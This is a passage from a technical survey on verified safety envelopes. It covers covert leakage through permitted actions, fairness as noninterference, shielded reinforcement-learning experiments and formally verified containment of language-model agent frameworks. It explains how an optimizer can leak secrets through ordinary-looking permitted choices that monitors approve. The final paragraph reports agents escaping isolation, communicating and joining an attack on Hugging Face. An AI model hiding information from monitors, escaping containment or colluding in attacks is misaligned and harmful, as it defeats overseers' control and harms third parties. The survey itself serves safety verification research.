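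An optimizer that makes only some of the permitted choices removes executions from *T*. The remaining set is still a subset of *P*, so ordinary properties still hold, but it may no longer be a member of **H**. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If the system is refined to always output the secret bit, its output reveals the secret.

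A hyperproperty survives every refinement exactly when it is subset-closed, meaning that whenever it accepts a set of executions, it also accepts every subset.

| Requirement | Does every refinement keep it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No execution hits the obstacle | Yes | Every remaining execution was already safe |
| Every execution reaches the destination | Yes | Every remaining execution already arrived |
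| Some execution reaches the destination | No | The optimizer may never choose that execution |
| The mean response time over all executions is below one second | No | The optimizer may keep only the slow executions |
| The possible outputs are the same for every secret | No | The optimizer may choose a different output for each secret |
| Executions that look the same to an observer at the start go on looking the same | Yes | Removing executions cannot create a new pair that differs |

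The requirement in the last row, observational determinism, protects secrets by forbidding any visible choice. The third row shows how an envelope can allow useful work and still permit a useless system.

### Ten bits a second

At 20 m/s, the braking car may coast or accelerate if the gap is more than 42.81 metres. An optimizer with access to a secret can coast to send a 0 and accelerate to send a 1. At one bit per decision and ten decisions a second, sending a 128-bit encryption key takes 12.8 seconds. If the gap starts at 630 metres, the envelope permits the sequence for every possible key, including all ones, which would bring the car to 45.6 m/s. To read the key, an observer would have to detect speed changes of 0.2 m/s ten times a second. Noisy measurements would lower the transmission rate.

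McIver and Morgan show that a program free to choose any of n values for a visible variable can leak log₂ n bits of a secret, or the whole secret if it is smaller than that. Braking gives the car a third option and raises the limit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per decision. At gaps between 42.00 and 42.81 metres, the car may only coast or brake, so the limit is one bit. Below 42 metres it must brake, so it can leak nothing.

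The timing of actions can also carry information. Jaeger and Hardin tighten their specification so that the list of accounts depends only on which accounts exist, but the malicious developer can still make the program wait longer for some passwords than for others. The car's controller could also vary its timing, because it can safely make a decision early.

A run-time checker would approve each of these actions, just as it would approve a deceptive message sent through a permitted channel. The leak might not be visible in the record of a single trip either, since coasting and accelerating are both ordinary driving. An investigator would have to compare trips that differ only in the secret to detect it.

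### Equal treatment

One risk of AI that Dalrymple and colleagues list is that its decisions may systematically disadvantage certain groups. Suppose a lender's specification requires refusing applicants with a credit score below 6 and permits either answer for everyone else. An optimizer could then approve every man who scores 6 or more and refuse every woman. No single decision would break the specification, so someone would have to compare decisions to detect the unequal treatment.

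Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, connect this to secrecy by treating an applicant's group as the secret. Let *P*(*g*, *u*) be the decision for someone in group *g* with other characteristics *u*. The program satisfies noninterference if

*P*(*g*₁, *u*) = *P*(*g*₂, *u*) for all groups *g*₁ and *g*₂ and every *u*.

If group membership is statistically independent of applicants' other characteristics, noninterference implies demographic parity, meaning that every group has the same approval rate. Demographic parity does not imply noninterference, however. Suppose there are two groups, numbered 1 and 2, and each applicant has a random number, 1 or 2. A program that approves applicants whose random number matches their group number approves half of each group, but every applicant would get the opposite decision if they belonged to the other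 group.

Independence is a strong assumption. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another score at least 6, a lender that approves applicants solely on whether they reach that score satisfies noninterference but approves the groups at different rates. The designers have to decide whether they want noninterference or equal approval rates.

A single sequence of decisions is enough to measure approval rates, so a shield can control them while the system runs. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) consider a website that shows advertisements for two companies, A and B, which bid equal amounts. After an initial period, A's share should stay between 40 and 60 per cent, and in the long run it should approach 50 per cent. A simple shield intervenes only when the next choice would take A's share outside the permitted range. If the optimizer always proposes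 B, this shield keeps A at about 40 per cent forever, which meets the short-term requirement but not the long-term one. Strict alternation between the companies meets both requirements but leaves the optimizer no choice.

Cano and colleagues' energy shield instead reverses decisions at random, with a probability that increases as the share moves away from the target. Their proofs mainly cover a decision-maker that picks A with a fixed probability, and they say that the guarantees weaken if that probability changes. Bias can also persist, because the probability of a reversal falls to zero at the target. For example, if the probability of a reversal is 4(*m* − ½)², where *m* is A's share so far, an optimizer that always proposes B leaves A with 25 per cent in the long run. A steeper function brings the share closer to half but makes the shield intervene more.

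### Remedies and the freedom they remove

Engineers can specify secrecy or equal treatment directly and prove it by self-composition, which analyses several copies of a system side by side. For the car, they would give two copies the same gap and speed but different keys, and prove that both always choose the same action. Clarkson and Schneider prove that *k* copies are enough for any requirement whose violations always show up in at most *k* finite executions. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends the method to a larger class of requirements. *CertiFair* (2022) uses the same idea to check that neural networks treat similar individuals alike.

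Engineers can use self-composition to prove a property of a whole policy, which the definition of guaranteed safe AI allows, but they must repeat the proof after retraining. An envelope that only lists permitted actions cannot express such properties. Hyperproperties can sometimes be enforced at run time, but this takes a lot of computation. The tool in *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) could not finish a necessary construction within two hours when it had to compare more than two executions.

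Another remedy is to restrict the choice. Jaeger and Hardin could require the login manager to list accounts in ascending order, but they consider fully determined specifications impractical in general. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) forbids only choices that an observer can see, and cites the verification of seL4 and other systems as evidence that engineers can work with this restriction. The restriction suits an operating-system kernel, which can make many decisions that its users can't see. It would leave a car's optimizer nothing to decide, because every action of the car is visible from the road.

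A milder restriction is to withhold the secret from the optimizer. The optimizer can still choose any action, but it cannot base its choice on the secret. A driving controller has no need for an encryption key, so withholding the key does not impair its driving. But it does need to know the passenger's destination, which may also be confidential. In lending, removing the applicant's group from the data does not help if other data reveal it.

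Designers can also randomize the choice outside the optimizer's control. McIver and Morgan point out that a fair coin flip has no refinement except itself, so an implementer who must include one cannot replace it with a convenient outcome. Suppose a separate device sometimes overrides the car's optimizer and tosses a coin to choose between coasting and accelerating, and an observer cannot tell when. Both actions are permitted, so the safety proof still holds. The standard formula for noisy-channel capacity gives the following limits.

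| Share of decisions made by the coin | Highest rate of leakage (bits per second) | Approximate time to send a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13 seconds |
| 50 per cent | 1.9 | 68 seconds |
| 90 per cent | 0.07 | 30 minutes |
| All | 0 | Never |

If the optimizer gives up half of the decisions, about four-fifths of the leakage disappears, but the leakage reaches zero only when the optimizer has no freedom left. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) describes probabilistic noninterference, a strict standard that requires every sequence an observer might see to have the same probability whatever the secret is. If the optimizer knows the key and may use it, only the last row is certain to meet this standard. The drivers at the junction need less randomization. If a coin flip decides even one light in a hundred, the east road keeps getting green lights with probability 1.

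The remaining remedy is to change the definition of refinement. Mantel worked on this problem in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (2001), and Morgan later proposed a definition for sequential programs. Morgan adds a "shadow" to the program's state: the set of values the secret could still have, given the program's text and everything the observer has seen. A refinement must not make this set smaller than the specification would. Suppose the secret is 0, 1, 2 or 3. A program that chooses any visible value leaves all four possibilities. One that publishes whether the secret is odd or even leaves two, and one that publishes the secret leaves one, so neither is a valid refinement of the first. A program that always publishes 0 is a valid refinement, because it also leaves all four. Erasing a published value does not enlarge the shadow, because the observer has already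 seen it.

Morgan tests the definition on a puzzle in which three cryptographers at dinner want to find out whether one of them paid the bill, without revealing who. Each pair tosses a coin that the third cannot see. Each cryptographer then has three bits, the two coins they can see and whether they paid, and announces 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. When they apply the same rule to the three announcements, each coin is counted twice and cancels out, which leaves only whether somebody paid. Morgan derives this protocol from its specification using only steps that preserve secrecy. In a variant, each cryptographer adds one coin to their own bit and subtracts the other. The final answer is still correct, so ordinary refinement accepts the variant, but Morgan's definition rejects it because anyone who announces 2 must have paid.

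This definition restricts the optimizer less than a ban on visible choices, because it excludes only implementations that reveal more than the specification does. But to apply it, engineers need to know how the program uses the secret, which they cannot learn from a list of its permitted actions. If the optimizer is a neural network with access to the secret, they have to analyse the network itself.

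## Experiments with learning agents inside verified limits

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical score its designers define. It has to try bad actions to find out they are bad, so a safety envelope can prevent harm during training as well as afterwards. Researchers usually test this by training one agent with a safety envelope and another without one, then comparing how often each violates the specification and how much reward it earns.

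### Shields from temporal logic

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues reported early experiments of this kind in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), presented at a conference in 2018. They wrote specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time, and computed the largest envelope from a rough model of the surroundings.

One task was to run a 100-litre hot-water tank using little energy. An open valve adds one to two litres a second, and users draw up to one litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve could add six litres before it can close. The learner has to discover how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which is not in the specification.

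Most of the learners used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. For the car and the video game, a neural network made the estimates.

| Task | What the shield prevents | Result without a shield | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in two grid worlds | Hitting a wall or an opponent, or staying on a bomb | Violations during training | No violations, and usually faster learning |
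| Car circling a block | Hitting a wall | Still crashed at the end of training | Never crashed, and learned faster |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | Running out of oxygen, or surfacing too early | Similar score | Similar score, with no violations |
| Hot-water tank | Overflowing, running dry or switching too soon | Found an optimal policy | Found an optimal policy much sooner |

In *Seaquest*, the learner received only images of the screen, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board directly from the simulator. The shield could stay simple even though the learner's task was complicated, but it relied on exact readings.

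### Shields that accept some risk

These shields forbid every action that might lead to a violation. In the arcade game *Pac-Man*, where ghosts chase the player through a maze, there may be no action that is certain to be safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018; published at a conference in 2020) instead describes a shield that compares each action with the safest one available. If the safest action has risk *p*, the shield permits any action whose risk is at most *p*/δ, where the designers choose δ between 0 and 1. With *p* at 1 per cent and δ at 0.1, the agent may take actions with a risk of up to 10 per cent.

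The risk figures assume that the agent will take the safest actions from then on. An agent that keeps taking permitted risks can still be very likely to lose, because small risks add up over a long run.

Jansen and colleagues learned the ghosts' behaviour by observing them in small mazes, then calculated risks over the next ten steps. The positions of the uneaten dots affect the score but not the danger, and leaving them out reduced one model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². Treating each ghost separately reduced the calculations further. The largest maze still took about six hours to compute. The learner used a simple form of Q-learning and trained for 300 games.

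| Maze size and number of ghosts | Average score without a shield | Average score with a shield | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0 | 0 |

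The scores combine performance and safety. A win adds 500 points and a loss subtracts 500, so in the smallest maze the higher win rate accounts for about 800 of the 895 points gained. In the largest maze, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop the ghosts from surrounding the player, although the shielded agent collected more dots first. The unshielded learner was a weak baseline, winning at most 4 per cent of its games.

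In a second task, a forklift had to deliver packages without colliding with other forklifts. Its win rate rose from 16 per cent with no shield to 31 per cent when the shield covered the two crossings nearest the exit, and to 71 per cent when it covered eight. Covering more crossings made little difference, so a shield may need to operate only in a few dangerous places.

### When the world leaves the model

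Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), tested what happens when the model is wrong. Their method, justified speculative control, derives two monitors from a machine-checked proof. One checks whether an action is inside the envelope, and the other checks whether the model allows the last change in the world. As long as it does, the learner may choose only permitted actions. After a mismatch, the learner may choose any action, because the proof no longer justifies the restriction. Many other designs would switch to a backup controller at this point.

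The task was adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting it or losing track of it. Fulton and Platzer trained one Q-learning agent with the method and another without it, then ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states. They repeated the experiment with a 5 per cent chance of a sudden error of two units in the distance between the cars. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

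| Learner and conditions | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| No envelope, accurate model | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Envelope, with sudden errors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| No envelope, with sudden errors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The envelope prevented the crashes, but the car still fell behind from 96 per cent of starting states. Fulton and Platzer's figures show that their agent fell behind more often than the ordinary one, although they write that it did so less often. Among the runs without a crash, the car followed steadily in 3.7 per cent with the envelope and 3.1 per cent without it. The envelope mostly replaced crashes with falling behind, which its specification allows.

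Fulton and Platzer attribute the five crashes with sudden errors to the errors themselves. They also tried rewarding the agent for returning to conditions that the model describes. At the highest error setting, crashes fell from 41 to 34 with this reward, a difference too small to show that the reward helps.

Their next paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), acknowledges that none of the earlier methods, including justified speculative control, gives a formal guarantee once the modelling assumptions fail. The new method starts with several candidate models instead of one, and the agent discards those that its observations contradict. The guarantee therefore holds only if the candidates include an adequate model.

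### Learned models and limited sight

More recent work lets the envelope change as the agent learns. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts with an envelope that is safe for every value an unknown quantity might have, then widens it as measurements rule out the worst values. For example, a train may have to stop before a given point on a track of unknown slope. A downhill slope lengthens the stopping distance, so the initial envelope is based on the steepest slope the designers consider possible. Measurements along the track justify tighter bounds on the slope, which let the train brake later. The safety proof covers all valid bounds, so nobody has to repeat it during the journey.

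The measurements are noisy, so a new bound might be wrong, and each new bound uses part of a risk budget. The agent learns when to use the budget and how many measurements to combine. It must choose the measurements without seeing their values, because it could otherwise pick ones whose noise makes the track look safer than it is.

Feng and colleagues compared this adaptive shield with a fixed shield that kept its initial assumptions, and with no shield. They averaged the results over several runs. No agent with either shield crashed during or after training.

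| Task | Return without a shield | Return with the fixed shield | Return with the adaptive shield | Crashes without a shield: training / testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 / 1.3 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks with accurate sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 / 0 |
| Train on varied, smoother tracks with noisier sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 / 0.7 |
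| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 / 0.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 / 25.0 |

In the river task, a small test of partial observation, the robot doesn't know where the bridge is and can see it only from nearby with its lamp on. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. With the fixed shield, the robot could never establish that crossing was safe, so it didn't learn the task. Finding a single hidden bridge is much simpler than inferring other drivers' intentions, which a car can't observe directly and which may change.

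Feng and colleagues still need designers to state how quickly the slope can change and how the sensor noise is distributed. Methods that learn more of the model tend to offer less protection at the start. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses data to learn a model of how the system moves and to estimate that model's uncertainty. Inaccurate uncertainty estimates led to violations early in training, but by the end the shield prevented all violations. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran each of 21 configurations 100 times. In most environments, its learned shield allowed about as many violations as an ideal shield used for comparison.

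When the state space is large, researchers mostly avoid modelling the whole task. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires only the part of the model that affects safety. Jansen and colleagues similarly ignored the dots in *Pac-Man*. This approach works less well when nearly everything in the environment can affect safety.

### Proving that a trained network stays inside

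Designers can avoid a run-time shield by proving that the trained network never chooses a forbidden action. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, do this by proving refinement. They start with an envelope and an invariant that somebody has already proved safe, then search for an input with two properties:

- The situation satisfies the invariant.
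- The network's action lies outside the envelope.

If no such input exists, the network refines the envelope, and the envelope's safety proof applies to the network for an unlimited time. The search does not have to simulate the physical system because the proof already covers the system's motion. The search must cover every possible input to the network and handle the curved boundaries of real envelopes, which are beyond standard network verifiers. Teuber and colleagues first approximate the curves with straight lines, then check each apparent counterexample exactly.

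The main test concerned networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The networks imitate ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system whose original decision rules fill a large numeric table. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) had proved similar networks safe within certain limits on how the aircraft move, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed those limits.

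Teuber and colleagues examined encounters with an intruder in level flight, 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near-collision. They checked the networks separately for each previous piece of advice to the pilot.

| Previous advice | Result | Total time (hours) | Regions with counterexamples | Time to the first counterexample (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | 0 | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | 0 | – |
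| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 2 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 5 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 58 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 22 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 83 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 32 |

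In one counterexample, the network's advice to the pilot switches from climbing to descending at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. The two safe results apply only to intruders flying level and exclude situations in which the network gives no warning. A partial search of other encounters found counterexamples for these two cases as well.

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer a simulated zeppelin in changing winds. It performed very well on average in tests, but the proof search showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

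Network size limits this method more than it limits a run-time shield. The largest networks in these experiments had 270 units, and the method's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of units.

### What the envelope costs in reward

In theory, an agent with a shield can earn as much reward as the best safe policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* for a shield that enforces the largest envelope and changes an action only when it would leave that envelope. A safe policy uses only permitted actions, so the shield never alters it and it earns its full reward. Anything the agent does through the shield is also safe, so the agent cannot earn more than the best safe policy.

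The theorem applies to the final result of a learning method that converges, and it assumes that the environment's rules do not change. It does not cover a shield with a smaller envelope, such as one that keeps the water tank below five litres. That shield would be safe, but the agent could never learn to fill the tank to nine litres, however long it trained.

In experiments by Feng and colleagues, the fixed shield had the lowest return on every task. The adaptive shield recovered 54 to 89 per cent of the lost return on the three train tasks, 95 per cent on the aircraft task and all of it on the river task. Most of the loss therefore came from the fixed shield's lack of information about the environment. On the hilly-track task, however, even the adaptive shield had a clearly lower return, 7.0 compared with 8.3 for an agent that sometimes crashed.

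Safety limits can reduce an agent's reward even when the model behind them is accurate, because in some environments risky actions earn more. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* accepts lower reward in such environments in exchange for safety. Many other experiments cannot measure this loss because they subtract points for unsafe events. In the four benchmarks of *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, every unsafe state has a negative reward and every safe state has a reward of zero or more.

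Oh and colleagues tested their approach on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. They report that their agents committed no violations during training and finally performed as well as or better than unfiltered baselines. An unfiltered agent can also follow any safe policy, so if it earns less reward, it has not found the best policy available to it.

### Faster learning, and some distortion

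Shields often speed up learning because the agent spends less time on failures and restarts. In one task in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent has to reach a goal while an adversary tries to catch it. The shielded agent learned quickly, whereas the unshielded one never learned to escape and its reward stayed low. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding* studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Shields helped most when there was little data, and with enough data, agents with and without shields tended to perform similarly.

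A shield's effect on how often an agent reaches its goal can depend on the learning method. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) tested two methods on a standard task in which a weak car has to climb a hill. The shield improved safety for both, but one method reached the goal in more of its runs with the shield and the other in slightly fewer.

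An agent that trains without a shield and acquires one later may keep proposing a forbidden action while the shield keeps correcting it, which produces jerky movement called chattering. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, demonstrated the problem on a small real drone. With the shield on, a controller trained with it flew more smoothly and accurately than one trained without it, which followed its path poorly. This result is compatible with the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which requires the agent to train in the environment that the shield creates but not to know that the shield exists.

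Researchers disagree about whether to penalize an agent when the shield corrects it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by subtracting a penalty that grew with the square of the correction. But in the larger grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, only a shielded agent without penalties found the best route. That agent also ranked three actions at a time, so the shield could choose the highest-ranked permitted one instead of an arbitrary replacement. Agents that offered a single action found a worse route even without penalties. A penalty can steer an agent away from the edge of the envelope even where the best route runs along it, but chattering also has drawbacks, so the right choice may depend on the task.

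Changing the shield during training can also set the agent back. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding*, reward fell when the shield first updated, after 1,000 episodes, and recovered as the agent adapted. Oh and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed shield.

### Reliance on the shield

An agent that trains with a shield may never learn to be safe without it. Suppose the water tank is full and the agent proposes to add two litres, but the shield drains a litre instead. If the learning method credits the resulting reward to the agent's proposal, the agent learns that adding two litres to a full tank works as well as draining it. The agent then has no reason to stop proposing to add water, and the tank would overflow if the owner removed the shield.

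Alshiekh and colleagues concluded that the shield must stay on after training, because penalties discourage forbidden proposals but do not guarantee that the final policy never makes them. This problem occurred in the experiments on recovery-based shielding, where the underlying policy was still unsafe at the end of training and the system avoided violations only because the shield overrode it.

An agent's reliance on its shield is harmless as long as the shield works, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume that it always will. Training without a shield is not a reliable alternative, since the unshielded agents of Feng and colleagues still crashed on four of the five tasks after training. But reliance makes a shield failure more dangerous, and good behaviour with the shield on is not evidence that the agent could do without it. To check whether it could, engineers have to test the agent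 in a simulator with the shield off or analyse its network, as Teuber and colleagues do. A network would still need a shield in the regions where they find counterexamples, and they suggest using these regions to retrain the network or build a backup controller.

### From simulators to open environments

A simulation can show how an envelope affects learning when the envelope's model is correct. It can also expose programming errors, because a violation in a world that matches the model must come from the implementation. But, as with the simulated F-16s, it cannot reveal errors in a model that the simulator and the shield share. Alshiekh and colleagues, for instance, gave the shield an exact description of their grid worlds.

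Simulations of this length also cannot confirm risks as low as those established by the proofs. In the aircraft task, Feng and colleagues allowed a risk of one in ten million per episode. A training run had 400,000 steps and at most 40 steps per episode, so it contained at least 10,000 episodes. Even if none failed, 10,000 episodes would show only that the risk is below about 4 in 10,000, according to the formula that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use for trials without a failure. The one-in-ten-million figure therefore depends entirely on the proof and its assumptions.

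Researchers can deliberately make a simulator depart from the shield's model, as Fulton and Platzer did, but this tests a system only against the errors they thought to include. An open environment can also contain objects the model has no variables for, sensors that fail in new ways, and people who change their behaviour in response to the system. The drone experiment is stronger evidence on this point because the errors came from real air and motors, but it took place in a laboratory with a known path and known boundaries.

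A monitor that compares the world with the model can detect some departures from the model, but only after they have happened. In the cruise-control experiment, when the cars were less than two units apart, a sudden error of two units could cause a crash before the monitor had anything to compare.

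## Verified software limits around language-model agents

A language-model agent acts mostly through other software, which engineers can inspect and restrict more easily than a physical environment such as a road. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called a framework or harness, carries out the action the text describes, such as opening a file, and returns the result. If the framework is the model's only route to the outside world, any limits proved for the framework also apply to the agent, whatever text the model produces.

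*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives such a proof. It assumes nothing about the model except that each output reaches the framework as an action of a declared type, which is a fixed list of forms such as "read the file at this path" or "call this tool". The model may return any action on that list at any time. The framework then works as a shield, and the result is a case of the general theorem about permitted actions. Moon and Varshney add a way to connect the theorem to program code.

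### The refinement theorem

Two systems describe the framework. The abstract system, *M*, is a short description of what the framework should do. The concrete system, *I*, follows the program in more detail. Each has a set of states, a starting state and a set of possible steps. In a step, the framework starts in state *s*, receives action *a* from the language model, produces event *e* at its boundary with the outside world, and moves to state *s*′. If the framework refuses the action, *e* has no effect. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) defines which steps are acceptable.

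One relation matches abstract states with concrete states, and another matches abstract events with concrete events. The concrete system refines the abstract one if three conditions hold:

1. The two starting states match.
2. Suppose *s*_M and *s*_I match, and the concrete system can take a step from *s*_I on action *a*. The abstract system can then take a step from *s*_M on the same action, and the two events match, as do the two new states.
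3. If two steps match and the abstract step satisfies the policy Π_M, the concrete step satisfies the policy Π_I.

The theorem has two premises: every run of the abstract system satisfies Π_M, whatever actions arrive, and the concrete system refines the abstract one. The conclusion is that every run of the concrete system satisfies Π_I, whatever model supplies the actions.

The proof takes any run of the concrete system and builds a matching abstract run. The starting states match by condition 1. Whenever the current states match, condition 2 guarantees an abstract step on the model's next action that leads to matching states again. By induction, this gives a complete abstract run with the same actions as the concrete one. The abstract run satisfies Π_M at every step because the abstract system is safe for all sequences of actions. By condition 3, the concrete run therefore satisfies Π_I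 at every step.

For example, suppose an agent may read only files in the folder /work. The model outputs a request to read /work/notes, and the concrete program checks the path, updates its log and opens the file. The abstract system has no log, but it produces a matching read event. If the model then outputs a request to read /private/keys, the program rejects it, and the abstract system takes a step with no effect. Without the path check, the program would produce a read event for /private/keys. The abstract system has no matching step, so condition 2 would fail and nobody could complete the proof.

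The model can be any function from the history so far to the next action, so it can adapt to everything in that history. Moon and Varshney cover random choices by proving the result for each way those choices might turn out. They also require both systems to have a next step for every action, which excludes miracles (programs with no outcome).

### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines. Its users describe a workflow as a graph of nodes joined by labelled edges. Each node returns an action, and the framework follows the edge with that label. Moon and Varshney verified this loop for an interface with four kinds of action and a policy with three rules. The rules allow the agent to read files only in its workspace folder, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps.

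They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and compiled the verified program to Python. Engineers also use Dafny on a far larger scale. According to *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Amazon Web Services spent four years using it to build a new version of its authorization engine, which handles a billion requests a second.

Language models wrote most of the PocketFlow specification and proof. Dafny rejects invalid proofs, but it cannot check whether a specification is worth proving. A model that has seen the code might write a specification that only describes what the code already does. Moon and Varshney therefore put an "information barrier" in their pipeline. The model that writes the safety property sees the types of the actions and a template for the property, but not the program.

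Before the final proof, each specification has to pass three checks:

- Dafny can read it and finds no type errors within 30 seconds.
- The proof fails when the pipeline removes nearly all of the invariant and empties the supporting arguments. If it still succeeded, the specification would demand too little.
- The proof fails when a language model inserts a plausible mistake into it.

They ran the pipeline with and without the barrier on two workflows, an agent that reads files and an agent that looks up documents before it answers a question. Every path through both workflows passed the checks, and Dafny completed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each of the four runs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Runs without the barrier used 25 to 56 per cent more tokens because the models also had to read the code.

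These figures show that the method takes little work for a very small framework. The proof for an interface with dozens of action types would need more cases, and Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks such as LangChain to future work.

### A valid proof that protects nothing

One specification that passed every check left the agent's most important action unrestricted. The document agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, and its program recorded the documents it read in a field called docs_read. The template had a field for tool calls, with the rule that every recorded call must be to a tool on the approved list, but it had no field for documents read.

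With the barrier, the language model could not see the program's field names, so it used the tool-call field to stand for documents. The rule then restricted which documents the agent could read, although under a misleading name. Without the barrier, the model saw that docs_read was a separate field and wrote a specification in which the tool-call field never changes. The list of tool calls was therefore empty in every reachable state. Any statement about every item on an empty list is true, so Dafny correctly proved the rule, but nothing checked which documents the agent read.

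The second and third checks missed the problem because they damage a different part of the proof, which covers how the program's steps match the model. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each safety rule applies to something in at least one reachable state. This would have caught the empty list, but it would not catch an approved list that includes confidential documents.

*VerusEval* (2026) explains two simple ways a proof can be vacuous. Every program passes if no input can meet the specification's condition on inputs (the precondition), or if every output meets its condition on outputs (the postcondition). A specification can also be partly empty. In one of the paper's examples, a language model's specification requires the returned list to have the minimum length but doesn't require it to come from the set of candidates.

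Vacuity was common before language models wrote specifications. In 1997, researchers at IBM in Haifa reported that about 20 per cent of specifications typically passed vacuously when engineers first ran formal verification on a new hardware design, and that the cause was always a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. *Spec-Harness* (2026) found a similar share in software. Of 14,934 specifications written by language models and older tools and accepted by a verifier, 25.7 per cent imposed no requirement on the program. One method had a success rate of 38.5 per cent on a standard benchmark, but all 255 of its successes were the original program with no specification added.

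Software called "verified" can also depend on an unproved assumption. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a case in which Dafny assumed that a program would produce the expected results and left the program to check them when it ran. Dafny still proved some useful properties, including that the program would finish, but it did not prove that the results would be correct.

### What has to be trusted

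The trusted base in the PocketFlow case leaves out the language model, its training and its instructions. It includes:

- the safety policy, and the relations that match the program's states and events with those of the abstract system;
- Dafny's verifier and its compiler to Python;
- the code that converts the model's text into a typed action;
- the assumption that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface.

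The policy can be wrong in small ways. The machine-checked rule for files requires each recorded path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If the program compares only characters, /work/../private satisfies the rule, even though the two dots lead out of /work and into a different folder. Another part of the software has to resolve the path before the check.

If the conversion code misreads the model's text and supplies the wrong action, the agent may fail at its task, but the framework still checks that action against the policy. The conversion code endangers the guarantee only if it has side effects or supplies something that is not a valid action.

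The theorem also applies to a mathematical description of the concrete system, not directly to the running Python program. The description omits timing, hardware faults and what happens when several processes run at once. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is some evidence that the compilation worked, but the test would have missed any effect that bypassed the program's records.

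Security engineers call the last assumption in the list complete mediation. It fails if the agent can reach the network directly, exploit a flaw in the operating system, or call a Python function that has effects of its own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that a similar assumption failed in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

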